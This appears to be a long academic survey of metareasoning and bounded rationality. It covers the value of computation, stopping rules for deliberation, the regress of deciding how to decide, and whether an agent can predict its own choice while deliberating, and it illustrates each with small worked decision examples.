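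Even identical computations can have this effect. In the earlier example with tests that are 80 percent accurate, the second test raised the expected payoff by about 0.03 and the third by about 0.06. After a positive first result, one more test cannot change the agent's choice, but two more can if both are negative.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, the best policy also continues, so an agent following the rule never keeps thinking when it should stop. They also prove that stopping is correct if the rule would also call for stopping in every state the agent could reach by continuing. The example with two facts fails this condition, because the second check becomes valuable once the first fact turns out to be true.

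This condition sometimes gives a firm limit on deliberation. Suppose one option has a known success rate r, and the agent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for the other. After n simulations of the uncertain option, one more can add at most r(1 − r)/(n + 3) to the expected payoff. Once that is no more than the cost c of a simulation, no single simulation is worth running, then or later, because n only increases. The best policy therefore runs at most r(1 − r)/c − 3 simulations, which is never more than 1/(4c) − 3. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, this limit is 22, and at 0.001 it is 247.

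How much the one-step rule loses depends on the penalty for thinking. In an experiment with 25 options of unknown success rates, Hay and colleagues found that lowering the penalty for each simulation soon stopped helping the rule, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, did much better. In the example with two facts, it would find the plan to check both, since both concern option B. Callaway and colleagues used a simpler task, predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and found that a stopping rule a program had learned from practice scored about 20 percent better on average than the one-step rule.

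An agent also has to decide what to think about, and the best choice can depend on its safe option. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, a wide gamble is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a narrow gamble is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds. Learning the true value of either gamble reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the safe option is worth 0, the agent should examine the wide gamble first, which gives an expected net payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the narrow one. If the safe option is worth 1, it should start with the narrow gamble, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for the wide one. An agent therefore cannot always find the best computation by giving each one a fixed score and choosing the highest.

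Hay and colleagues tried these ideas on Go. Many Go programs used UCT, the search algorithm from the rover experiment, which borrows its method from gambling problems in which every trial costs real money. Simulating a bad move does no more harm than simulating a good one, but UCT still avoids moves that look bad, even when simulating them might change its choice. The borrowed method also has no rule for stopping. The researchers modified a strong program to stop once another simulation could add very little, and to save its unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the version with UCT.

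The benefit was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, using the saved simulations later helped little. The modified program also used a different method to choose which moves to simulate, so better stopping explains only part of the 64 percent.

### Monitoring an algorithm while it runs

An agent can fix its thinking time in advance or watch its progress and adjust. Suppose that after one minute an algorithm has either a good answer worth 8 or a poor one worth 4, with equal probability. A second minute turns a poor answer into a good one and leaves a good answer unchanged, and each minute of thinking lowers the payoff by 2. An agent that always stops after one minute averages 6 − 2 = 4, and one that always takes two minutes gets 8 − 4 = 4. An agent that checks after one minute, and continues only if the answer is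 poor, gets 6 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 5.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, show how to calculate the best policy of this kind. The designer first compiles a performance profile from past runs. It gives the probability Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) that an answer of quality qᵢ will reach quality qⱼ if the algorithm runs for a further time Δt. The designer also specifies U(q, t), the utility of an answer of quality q at time t. The value of having quality qᵢ at time t is then

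V(qᵢ, t) = max{ U(qᵢ, t), Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) · V(qⱼ, t + Δt) }.

The agent should stop when U(qᵢ, t), the value of acting now, is at least as high as the value of continuing. It has to stop at the last permitted moment, so the designer starts the calculation there and works backwards. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of quality levels and in proportion to the number of time steps, so 100 levels and 60 steps require about 600,000 small operations. The designer does this calculation once in advance, and the agent only looks up the answer while it runs.

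This calculation avoids the flaw in the one-step rule, but Hansen and Zilberstein show that the one-step rule is often good enough. It is optimal if checking takes negligible time, the expected gain from another step never rises as the answer improves, and the cost of another step never falls as time passes. The route planner that halves its remaining gap every minute meets these conditions. They also cite a program for probabilistic reasoning that the rule can stop too soon, because its answers hardly improve at first and then improve substantially.

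The agent may not know how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a salesman who wants the shortest tour of a set of cities. A tour of length 260 is close to the best if the shortest tour has length 250, but far from it if the shortest has length 100, and the agent cannot tell which is true without knowing the length of the shortest tour. An agent can sometimes calculate a limit on how far its answer is from the best one, and use that limit to decide when to stop.

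### The cost of choosing computations well

Deciding what to think about can itself take a great deal of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three basic problems in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*.

One of them is about dividing a fixed amount of thinking time between several tasks. A newspaper company must plan delivery routes in three cities by morning, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computation would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. The extra hour changes the entire schedule, so the company cannot find the best schedule by adding one hour at a time.

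The problem is hard because some algorithms produce nothing during an initial setup period. The company has to choose which setup periods to spend time on, which is like choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If every task has diminishing returns from the beginning, the problem becomes easy, because the company can give each hour to the city where it saves the most.

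Another of their problems is deciding which options to evaluate before choosing one. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, and has time for two tests. It should test for silver, then test for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Choosing such tests well is at least as hard as the scheduling problem, even when each option allows only one test and its value can only be −1, 0 or 1.

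The remaining problem is the hardest, and it again shows the flaw in the one-step rule. A robot stops at a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain what the gap is. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. With time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land, even though that test is never enough alone. This plan has an expected value of 5/12, while starting with any other test gives at most 1/3. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

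These results cover the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they are not an argument against metareasoning. Practical cases may be much easier, and approximate answers may be good enough. Their proofs show that an agent does not always have enough computation to find the policy that is optimal under decision theory.

Lin and colleagues proved that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems. Citing this proof, Sezener similarly expects that an agent that already reasons well would often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer. A little metareasoning can still be better than either extreme. The agent would also have to decide how much metareasoning to do, which leads to a regress of deciding how to decide.

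### Which future decisions to think through now

An agent can also postpone a thought until the thought is needed. The woman with the doctor's appointment could work out what to do if the bus is late while she is still in her kitchen, or she could do it at the bus stop. Thinking in the kitchen delays her departure and is wasted if the bus comes on time. If she postpones the thinking, it delays her at the bus stop instead.

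In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) model this choice with an investor. She pays a cost I to start a project and one period later learns which of two equally likely markets she is in. In either market she can take a safe action with a known return or a risky action with an unknown one. In each period that she thinks about a market, she has a fixed chance of discovering what the risky action would return there, and otherwise learns nothing. The project is worth starting even if she always takes the safe action, so thinking can only help her choose a better action later, not change her decision to invest. Thinking ahead lets her choose that action without delay.

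Suppose the safe action returns 6, and the risky one returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 2 otherwise. Each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10 percent, and each period of thought succeeds half the time. The investor has four reasonable strategies. She can always take the risky action without thinking. She can invest at once and think when she learns which market she is in. She can think through one market before investing, and think through the other before investing only if the risky action isn't good in the first. Or she can work out a complete plan for both markets before she invests. The table gives the expected value of each strategy.

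| Cost of investing | Never think | Think on the spot | Think step by step | Plan completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.12 | 4.87 | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.87 | 2.09 | 2.12 |

When the project is cheap, the profit is large, so the investor loses a lot by delaying it to think. When the project costs 5, the profit is small and she loses little by delaying. She then prefers to think before she pays, so that she can collect her return soon after paying.

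The step-by-step strategy resembles satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. Critics objected that the idea left the standard of "good enough" unexplained. In this model, the standard follows from how much the investor loses by waiting. She has more to lose after good news about one market, so she stops thinking and invests, and less to lose after bad news, so she keeps thinking.

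Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also work out what an agent should think about first. It should begin with the situations that are most likely, have the highest payoffs, are easiest to think through or will require action soonest. Fast thinkers plan ahead less than slow ones because they lose little by thinking on the spot.

Having more possible futures can also make planning ahead less worthwhile. With many equally likely markets, thinking through any one of them is unlikely to help. In the example where the project costs 4, investing at once and thinking later is best with at least three markets, and if the project costs 5, with at least five.

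Short planning horizons made sense in the earlier models because distant forecasts were unreliable. This investor's thinking is never wrong, yet she may still postpone most of it only to save time. The model is deliberately simple, with only two rounds of choice. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud note that if she had to choose between several irreversible projects, bad news could become a reason to stop thinking.

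### A known cost and a correct model

All these models assume that the agent knows what its time is worth. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cost per computation is a simplification. An agent that misestimates this cost can choose a bad policy. In the example with two facts, an agent that believes each check costs 0.02 expects a net gain of 0.095 from being willing to make both. If each check really costs 0.10, checking costs 0.15 on average and improves the decision by only 0.125, so the agent would have done better to take option A immediately.

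These models also assume that the agent correctly predicts what thinking will yield. In the metalevel process, the agent's beliefs determine how likely each result is and how much its final choice is worth. The agent that mistook a coin flip for an accurate test could apply the stopping rule perfectly and still run a test that makes its choice worse, because the rule relies only on the agent's estimates.

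More deliberation with the same beliefs would not reveal the error. The agent would have to compare its past predictions with what happened, as Hansen and Zilberstein do when they compile a performance profile from earlier runs. Such a record helps only if the new problem resembles the old ones, and an agent may have no good way to tell whether an unfamiliar problem does.

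## The argument that deciding how to decide never ends

A planner that calculates when to stop thinking spends time on that calculation, and it could also ask how much time the calculation deserves. Some philosophers and economists have worried that such questions never run out. Suppose a walker reaches a fork as dark falls. She can go home through the woods or over the ridge, and before she picks a path she has to settle how to pick one. The regress of deciding how to decide needs four premises:

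1. Every decision needs a method, even if the method is to guess.
2. An agent must choose a method before using it.
3. Choosing a method is a decision.
4. Every decision takes at least some minimum amount of time, such as a second.

The walker therefore cannot pick a path until she has chosen a method, and cannot choose a method until she has chosen a way of choosing methods, and so on. She would have to make infinitely many decisions before her next step, and they would take forever because Premise 4 sets a minimum time for each one. Without that minimum, they might not take forever. If choosing the path took five minutes and each earlier decision took half as long as the one it prepared for, the whole series would take only ten minutes. Even then she could not begin, because every decision would need an earlier one.

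### Savage's worry and Hacking's reply

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but he suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1967 he gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, and decision theory requires people to act on all the logical consequences of what they know. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

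The walker has a smaller version of this problem. She knows the length and steepness of each stretch of the ridge path, and she knows her own pace. These facts determine whether she would get down before dark, but she hasn't done the sum. The woods path is worth 6 to her. The ridge path is worth 10 if she would get down in time and 0 if she wouldn't, and before doing the sum she thinks these equally likely. The sum takes three minutes, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.5. If she skips it, she takes the woods path and gets 6. If she does it, she averages 8, or 6.5 once the delay is subtracted. Ideal decision theory can't make this comparison, because it treats the sum as already done.

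The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probabilities*. Icard notes that philosophers often credit this paper with a new way to model people who have not worked out the consequences of what they know. Such a person can give some probability to a state of the world that logic rules out. The walker gives each of two answers to the sum a probability of one half, although arithmetic allows only one. Thinking rules out the other.

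Hacking did not find the regress paradoxical. He argued that a person can account for the effort of as many levels of thinking as she likes, but has to disregard the effort of the last decision about how to think. For example, a scientist might spend ten minutes with a pencil working out whether to calculate a quantity exactly or estimate it by random simulation, when the computation itself will take hours. Practical estimates of effort are only accurate to within one or two percent, so the ten minutes fall within the margin of error.

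Rounding alone cannot answer the regress, since infinitely many one-second decisions still take forever. Hacking's reply works because the scientist makes a last decision without first choosing how to make it, which contradicts premise 2. Icard objects that the last decision may not be quick, and asks how an agent could know that it is. If the walker spends a minute working out whether to do the sum, she loses the 0.5 she would have gained from doing it. If she spends two minutes and then does the sum, she ends up with 5.5, which is less than she would have got by taking the woods path at once.

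### Stopping by reflex

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected premise 2 in 1949. He argued that if intelligent action required intelligent reflection beforehand, that reflection would require further reflection, and so on. He concluded that people must be able to think appropriately without first considering what would be appropriate.

Icard describes an agent that could work this way. A simple check runs constantly and gives one of two results, think or act. The agent does not decide to run it, and it takes very little time. After "think", the agent can ask itself anything, including how it ought to be thinking, and then the check runs again. The agent can go up as many levels as it likes, but it never needs to finish a higher level before acting. For the walker, the check might be the alarm she feels as the light fades.

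Icard tested a related idea in a simulation. Each agent faced random decision problems and could draw samples from a model of the world before choosing, with a deduction from its payoff for each sample. Seven agents always drew a fixed number. Another first applied a crude rule that set the number according to the size of the deduction, from 15 samples when it was smallest to one when it was largest. Over 100,000 problems, the best fixed-number agents had an average payoff of 67.4. The agent with the rule averaged 68.5, even after Icard deducted the equivalent of one sample for applying the rule.

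The simulation shows that the benefit of a little metareasoning can outweigh the effort it takes. But Icard wrote the agent's rule, so the agent did not have to find it. Habit and experience may supply such rules for people, though a habit formed on summer evenings may work badly for the walker in November.

Icard also concludes that an agent cannot always consult decision theory about what to do. The claim that it can is inconsistent with two others that he keeps: that consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, and that the theory sometimes recommends no deliberation at all. In his example of the two highways, a driver already speeding towards the fork should simply take one. The driver can work out afterwards which one they should have taken, and may learn from it.

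### Optimising with the cost of optimising

Economists ran into the regress when they tried to include in their models the time and effort that thinking takes. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) calls the original problem P. For the walker, P is the problem of which path to take. F(P) is the problem of how much to think about P, given the time and effort involved. F²(P) is the problem of how much to think about F(P), and so on without end.

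The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt proposed in 1964 that a decision maker should stop calculating once more calculation is no longer worth the effort. Conlisk asks why someone who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. A model that stops at F(P) gives the walker 6.5 because it assumes that she finds the best amount of thinking without spending any time. If finding it takes her a minute, she gets 6. Adding F²(P) would count that minute but leave out the time she spends on F²(P).

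Conlisk sees no reason to expect the series to usually converge, or its limit to describe any real decision maker. He concludes that something other than optimisation has to end it, such as learning or a rule of thumb, and quotes the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." He accepts the regress as an objection to explaining all behaviour by optimisation, but he does not think people get stuck in it, because they use methods they never chose by optimising. He advises economists to study P and F(P) and ignore the rest, since F²(P) already seems "overly convoluted".

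That stopping point is arbitrary in that no calculation determines it. Conlisk considers a better defence, that people might learn the right amount of thinking through practice. For this to work, they must face a long run of problems that all need the same amount of thought and stay hard enough for thinking to matter, and they must converge on that amount. A walker who comes to such forks every week might learn to think for about three minutes.

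### Lipman's limit

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) argued that an economist can put the whole hierarchy into one problem. Level 0 contains the available actions, here the two paths. The walker is unsure which is better, so level 1 adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as doing the sum. She may also be unsure how long the sum will take, so level 2 adds procedures for finding that out. Each level keeps the options of the levels below.

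For any set of options D, let G(D) be the set an agent has once it can also investigate its uncertainty about the options in D. Lipman looks for a set D* with

G(D*) = D*.

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. At a fixed point, every way of thinking further about the options is already one of the options.

Pooling all the finite levels may still leave out one of the agent's options. An agent that is uncertain about every level in the pool could ask a question from the lowest level, then one that first becomes available a level higher, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, so the pool does not contain it either.

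Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels, numbering the higher ones with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the finite numbers. He calculates an upper limit on how many different histories of questions and answers any procedure can generate. He then proves that some level is so high that no procedure within this limit can draw on levels all the way up to it. Every procedure available at that level was already available at some lower one, so going higher adds no new procedures, and the hierarchy has reached a fixed point.

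The proof assumes a limit on how many levels a single computation can draw on at once, although the permitted number can be infinite. Lipman shows that there is no fixed point without such a limit, because the possible computations always outnumber the states meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about them. The finite levels are enough if the number of steps is limited, each computation has finitely many possible results, and no computation draws on more than some fixed finite number of levels. A walker with ten minutes of light to spare plausibly meets these conditions.

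Lipman argues that once the model contains every option for thinking further, an economist can consistently assume that the agent takes whichever option seems best to it. The walker's options include taking the woods path now, doing the sum, and spending a minute deciding whether to do the sum. The levels are steps in the economist's construction, so she does not go through them herself. Lipman in effect rejects premise 2 as a description of what she does.

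The result does little to show whether she chooses well. If she wrongly believes that the sum takes ten minutes, she expects to get only 3 from it and takes the woods path. In Lipman's model this choice is optimal because it is the best one given how her options seem to her. He acknowledges that his proof does not show how to construct the fixed point for a given problem, and that the model does not explain where the agent's perceptions come from. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the walker cannot learn everything about a way of thinking by using it.

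Lipman and Conlisk disagree less than they first seem to. Conlisk doubts that the limit of such a series describes a real decision maker, but Lipman needs it only to describe how a real decision maker sees her options. In Lipman's model, the walker compares her options using what he calls her "gut-level" view of them. Choosing this way is close to Johansen's decision on intuitive grounds, except that Lipman counts it as optimising.

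### What makes it rational to stop

Neither economist explains why the walker should trust a first impression. Lin makes this the central issue in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014). He observes that people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and asks what would make it rational to stop there. He thinks his solution suggests a new way of looking at Bayesian theory and at theories of adaptive rationality, which defend simple rules of thumb.

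Put this way, the regress does not prevent anyone from acting. Premise 2 is false as a claim about what agents can do, because a child can count on her fingers without first choosing that method. An agent would be stuck only if it followed the rule of choosing every method before using it.

The argument threatens justification if premise 2 is replaced with the claim that a decision is rational only if the agent has already justified the method used to make it. This version does not depend on time, so thinking faster would not help. Philosophers disagree about whether the justification has to be available to the agent. An internalist requires a reason the walker could recognise from her own point of view. An externalist can call her stop rational if stopping then was a good policy for someone in her position, even if she never considered the matter.

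The externalist answer ends the regress but gives no guidance to a walker who is wondering whether she has thought enough. The internalist answer can guide her, but it requires a reason that needs no further support, such as her seeing that daylight is fading.

A similar regress arises when people are unsure which norms to follow and look for a higher norm to decide. *Metanormative regress* (2024) argues that this regress forces philosophers to accept externalism, in the sense that at least one norm applies to all agents no matter what. Trammell (2021), whose approach is closer to Lipman's, shows that under certain conditions the hierarchy of uncertainty about norms converges on a definite value for each act in a finite set.

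The demand that an agent justify its method at every level is too strong. Anyone who accepts the regress argument has relied on some way of reasoning from premises to a conclusion without first justifying an infinite series of methods. If the demand were correct, nobody could be justified in accepting the argument for it.

### Good deliberation that leads to a worse act

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) connects the regress to a problem he calls rational irrationality. Someone looking for a hotel room decides to book the first one that costs under $150, lies within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She seems to have deliberated rationally but acted irrationally. The economist Frank Knight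 accepted this conclusion in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

The walker can end up in the same position. Suppose she reaches the fork later in the evening, when each minute of delay subtracts 1. Doing the sum would now leave her with 5 on average, while taking the woods path immediately would give her 6, so she should skip the sum. She has deliberated well even if she would have learned from the sum that the ridge was safe, and so missed a path worth 10.

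Thorstad considers two common replies. One, which he calls weakening, lowers the standard so that an act is rational if it is good enough. If 6 is good enough, the walker has acted rationally. The social theorist Jon Elster used this idea to answer the regress, proposing that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and settle for a satisfactory act. Thorstad replies that acting without further thought does not guarantee a satisfactory result, and that an agent may have to deliberate about what counts as satisfactory. The lower standard is also too permissive, because it allows someone to sell a house for an acceptable price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk.

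The other reply is indirection, on which an act is rational if rational deliberation produced it. The walker's choice of the woods path is then rational because it was rational to skip the sum. To apply this to the regress, one finds the best option in a limit such as Lipman's and counts everything that follows from that option as rational.

Thorstad's main objection to indirection uses a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Relying mostly on quick reasoning may be a good policy, because checking everything would take too much effort. There is also evidence that people who get the puzzle wrong sense that they might be mistaken. Their metareasoning may therefore be rational, even though their reasoning and their belief are not. Indirection rules this out, because it makes the belief rational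 whenever the metareasoning behind it was.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately, by the same demanding standard. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility, counting the time and effort it takes. The walker can therefore deliberate rationally and still act irrationally. Thorstad answers the regress by saying that she faces several problems, each with its own solution, and does not have to solve them all together. She probably faces only the lowest few, because people cannot deliberate at, say, the twelfth level, and at levels where they can, it may be rational not to.

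This removes premise 2, because the verdict on her act no longer depends on how she chose her method. It is less help to an agent that can deliberate at every level, a possibility Thorstad does not rule out. Each of that agent's problems may have a solution, but the agent could not work through infinitely many of them before dark.

His proposal also needs an answer to Savage's question about unfinished reasoning. By the probabilities the walker had at the fork, the woods path was worth 6 and the ridge 5, so her act was rational and there is no paradox. She acted irrationally only if the standard counts everything that follows from what she knew, including the result of the calculation she rightly skipped. Thorstad's treatment of the bat and ball suggests that he would count at least some of these consequences, but that puzzle takes a few seconds to solve, while computing the digit of π could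 take years.

Separate verdicts on acting and deliberating can also leave the walker without a way to choose what to do next. On the earlier evening, when the sum was worth doing, the best act by her current probabilities was to take the woods path, and the best way of deliberating was to stand still and calculate. She could not do both at once. To choose between them, she has to compare an act with a computation, as models of the value of computation do, and deliberating about that comparison uses up more daylight.

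## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

The walker at the fork thinks the sum is equally likely to favour the ridge or the woods, and she would follow the result, so she predicts that if she does the sum, she has an even chance of taking the ridge. Any estimate of the value of computation includes a forecast like this about one's own choice, because thinking can improve a decision only if it might change that decision. Yet some philosophers hold that people cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing among.

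Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi developed this view from the 1970s, and Levi summed it up in the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent gives none of its current options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both only to the choice the agent is making now. While the walker is deciding whether to do the sum, she may predict which path she will take afterwards, just as she might predict a stranger's choice.

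The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the current choice. Suppose the walker thinks she would get wet with probability 0.5 on the ridge and 0.1 in the woods. If her overall probability of getting wet were 0.3, her probability of taking the ridge would have to be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or one half. A defender of the strong thesis therefore has to say that she has no overall probability of getting wet either.

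### The argument from betting

Decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and she is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Her betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, which they take as her probability of rain. Spohn and Levi argued that this method fails when the bet is about her own choice.

Suppose the walker has decided against the sum, so that the woods path is worth 6 to her and the ridge 5. Someone offers her a bet that costs 4 and pays 6 if she takes the ridge. The bet would raise the ridge's value by 2, to 7, so she should buy the bet and take the ridge. A bet that costs 1 and pays 1.5 would raise it by only 0.5, to 5.5, so she should refuse that bet and walk through the woods. In both bets the price is two thirds of the prize, so a person with a betting rate for the ridge would treat them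 alike. Spohn concluded that only the net gain matters to her, and that she has no betting rate for the ridge.

Levi's version uses a bet on the path she already prefers:

1. Someone offers her a bet that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if she takes the woods path.
2. She now has four options. The woods path is worth 6.01 with the bet and 6 without it, and the ridge is worth 4.01 with the bet and 5 without it.
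3. Her best option is to buy the bet and take the woods path. The same is true at any price below 1, and at a price of exactly 1 she loses nothing by buying.
4. Her betting rate for the woods path is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take it.
5. By the weak thesis, an agent cannot choose something it is certain it will not do. The ridge is therefore not an option for her.

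The same reasoning would remove the inferior options from every decision, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has probabilities for her options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), he adds that she could have them without contradicting herself, but they would be useless for calculating expected utility, which he thinks is what probabilities are for.

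Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same gap in Frank Ramsey's original method of measuring belief through bets. A bet on one's own act adds a reward for that act, so accepting it shows what a person wants rather than what she expects. Ramsey wrote that a person's own act is not "an intellectual problem" for her while she deliberates about it. He did allow her to ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" about her future self.

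### Replies to the argument

Rabinowicz agrees that ordinary bets cannot measure these probabilities, but he doesn't conclude that they don't exist. An offer to bet on the ridge gives the walker a new reason to take the ridge, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Similarly, a warm thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop still had a temperature beforehand.

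He also objects to Levi's fourth step. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, the walker may be willing to take the woods path and buy the bet, but refuse to pay 1 for a bet that returns at most 1 if she has any doubt about which path she will take. Levi answers that such doubt can't arise. If she is choosing among the four options, then buying the bet and taking the woods path is a single option under her control. If she isn't choosing the path, she may assign it a probability, but then she isn't deliberating about it. This answer defends the calculation, but it doesn't show that the bets she makes in such a joint choice measure her beliefs, and Rabinowicz denies that they do.

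Rabinowicz describes one arrangement that could reveal the probability an agent gives to her own act. She agrees to a price for a bet on the act without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the agreement gives her no motive to act either way. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 to taking the ridge, and the bet pays 10 if she takes it. At a price of 4 she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy, and at a price of 2 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. If she guards against the worse case, she will accept only a price of 3. Rabinowicz admits that people usually have some idea which side they will have to take.

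Spohn argues more simply that probabilities for one's options play no part in choosing between them. White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, illustrates this with someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and judges that she will probably stay there. If she decided to get up because of this prediction, it would no longer hold, and her reason would disappear. If she took it as a reason to stay in bed, she would be treating something she can still change as settled.

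Rabinowicz replies that such a prediction can still guide deliberation. If an option looks unattractive and the agent is unlikely to choose it, she can spend less time thinking about it. This is useful to a bounded planner, which has to leave most of its options unexamined. It is also risky, because an option the planner ignores as unlikely will stay unlikely even if it is the best one.

### Gaps in belief

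Suppose a diner thinks in the afternoon that there is a 50 percent chance he will order red wine. According to the strong thesis, he no longer has a probability for that order when he starts choosing at seven, and he has one again only once he has decided. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects to such gaps because the diner has learned nothing that would justify them. He also points out that the diner usually knows more about his own intentions than the waiter does, yet under the thesis only the waiter may have a probability for what he will order. In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova summarises Hájek as arguing that the thesis has absurd consequences and only bad arguments in its favour.

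Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that anyone who needs time to process evidence has gaps of this kind. Their detective, Marple, is 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler is guilty. At lunch she discovers new evidence and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is still 75 percent confident, but nobody, including Marple, has a better figure until she finishes.

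The comparison is imperfect because Marple has new evidence and the diner has none. Liu and Price therefore add an explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, when someone asks what you are about to do, you normally answer by deciding what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. He can say what he expects only by deciding whether to have toast. She could sensibly ask what he expects to order tomorrow, because he doesn't have to decide that yet.

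Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. An agent could store the probability it had before deliberating, or carry a phone that predicts its choices. Whether it then "has" a probability for its current options depends on what counts as a belief and whether the phone counts as part of the agent.

They say the same about the philosopher James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis. Joyce treats a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, so a walker who is inclined towards the ridge has some degree of belief that she will take it. But he also thinks it is always a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. He holds that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, and Levi would have little reason to disagree.

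A substantive disagreement about decision theory remains. Levi thinks that several well-known theories, including causal decision theory, conflict with one another only in problems where the agent assigns probabilities to its own options, and that such problems are therefore not genuine decisions. Joyce denies that causal decision theory requires agents to predict their own acts.

### Certainty about an undecided choice

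Most people in this dispute accept some form of the weak thesis, but Hieronymi argues in a draft paper, *Prediction and Decision* (2026), that people can be certain what they will choose and still have to choose it. In her view, reasons for a prediction and reasons for a decision bear on different questions. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose has evidence about whether she will lose, such as her opponent's record, while a player who decides to lose has reasons that bear on whether to lose, such as a bribe. Both expect to lose, but evidence that a player will lose, however strong, is not a decision to throw the match.

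The two kinds of reasoning can still affect each other. The player might decide to throw the match because she predicts that she will lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Hieronymi therefore rejects the common idea that people must switch between an observer's viewpoint and an agent's.

Her main example is a woman considering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that she will, and she trusts the friend's judgement enough to be certain of it herself. She hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting as the friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she has no need to doubt the prediction, and her growing agreement confirms that the friend knows her well. Because her certainty comes from the friend, the example answers the objection that anyone so certain must already have decided.

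Hieronymi argues that a decision is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Someone with a 30 percent chance of developing an incurable genetic disease is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide if no choice affects the risk. The prospective parent is certain of the outcome, but only because she is certain of the decision that will produce it, so she still has to make that decision. If this is right, the weak thesis is too strong, and Levi's argument fails at its fifth step. Levi could reply that the parent is not seriously considering the alternative, and Hieronymi would agree that she doesn't need to picture in detail a future without the child.

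### Planning around one's own failures

A planner can also predict a later choice that it would regret. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed such a case in 1986. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it.

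Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. The best plan is to accept and write. Possibilists conclude that he should accept, because only his own later choices could stop him from carrying it out. Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, who hold that what he would actually do after accepting matters. They concluded that he should decline, but also that he ought to accept and write. These two verdicts have the same structure as the motorist's willingness to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate alone, though they sound contradictory.

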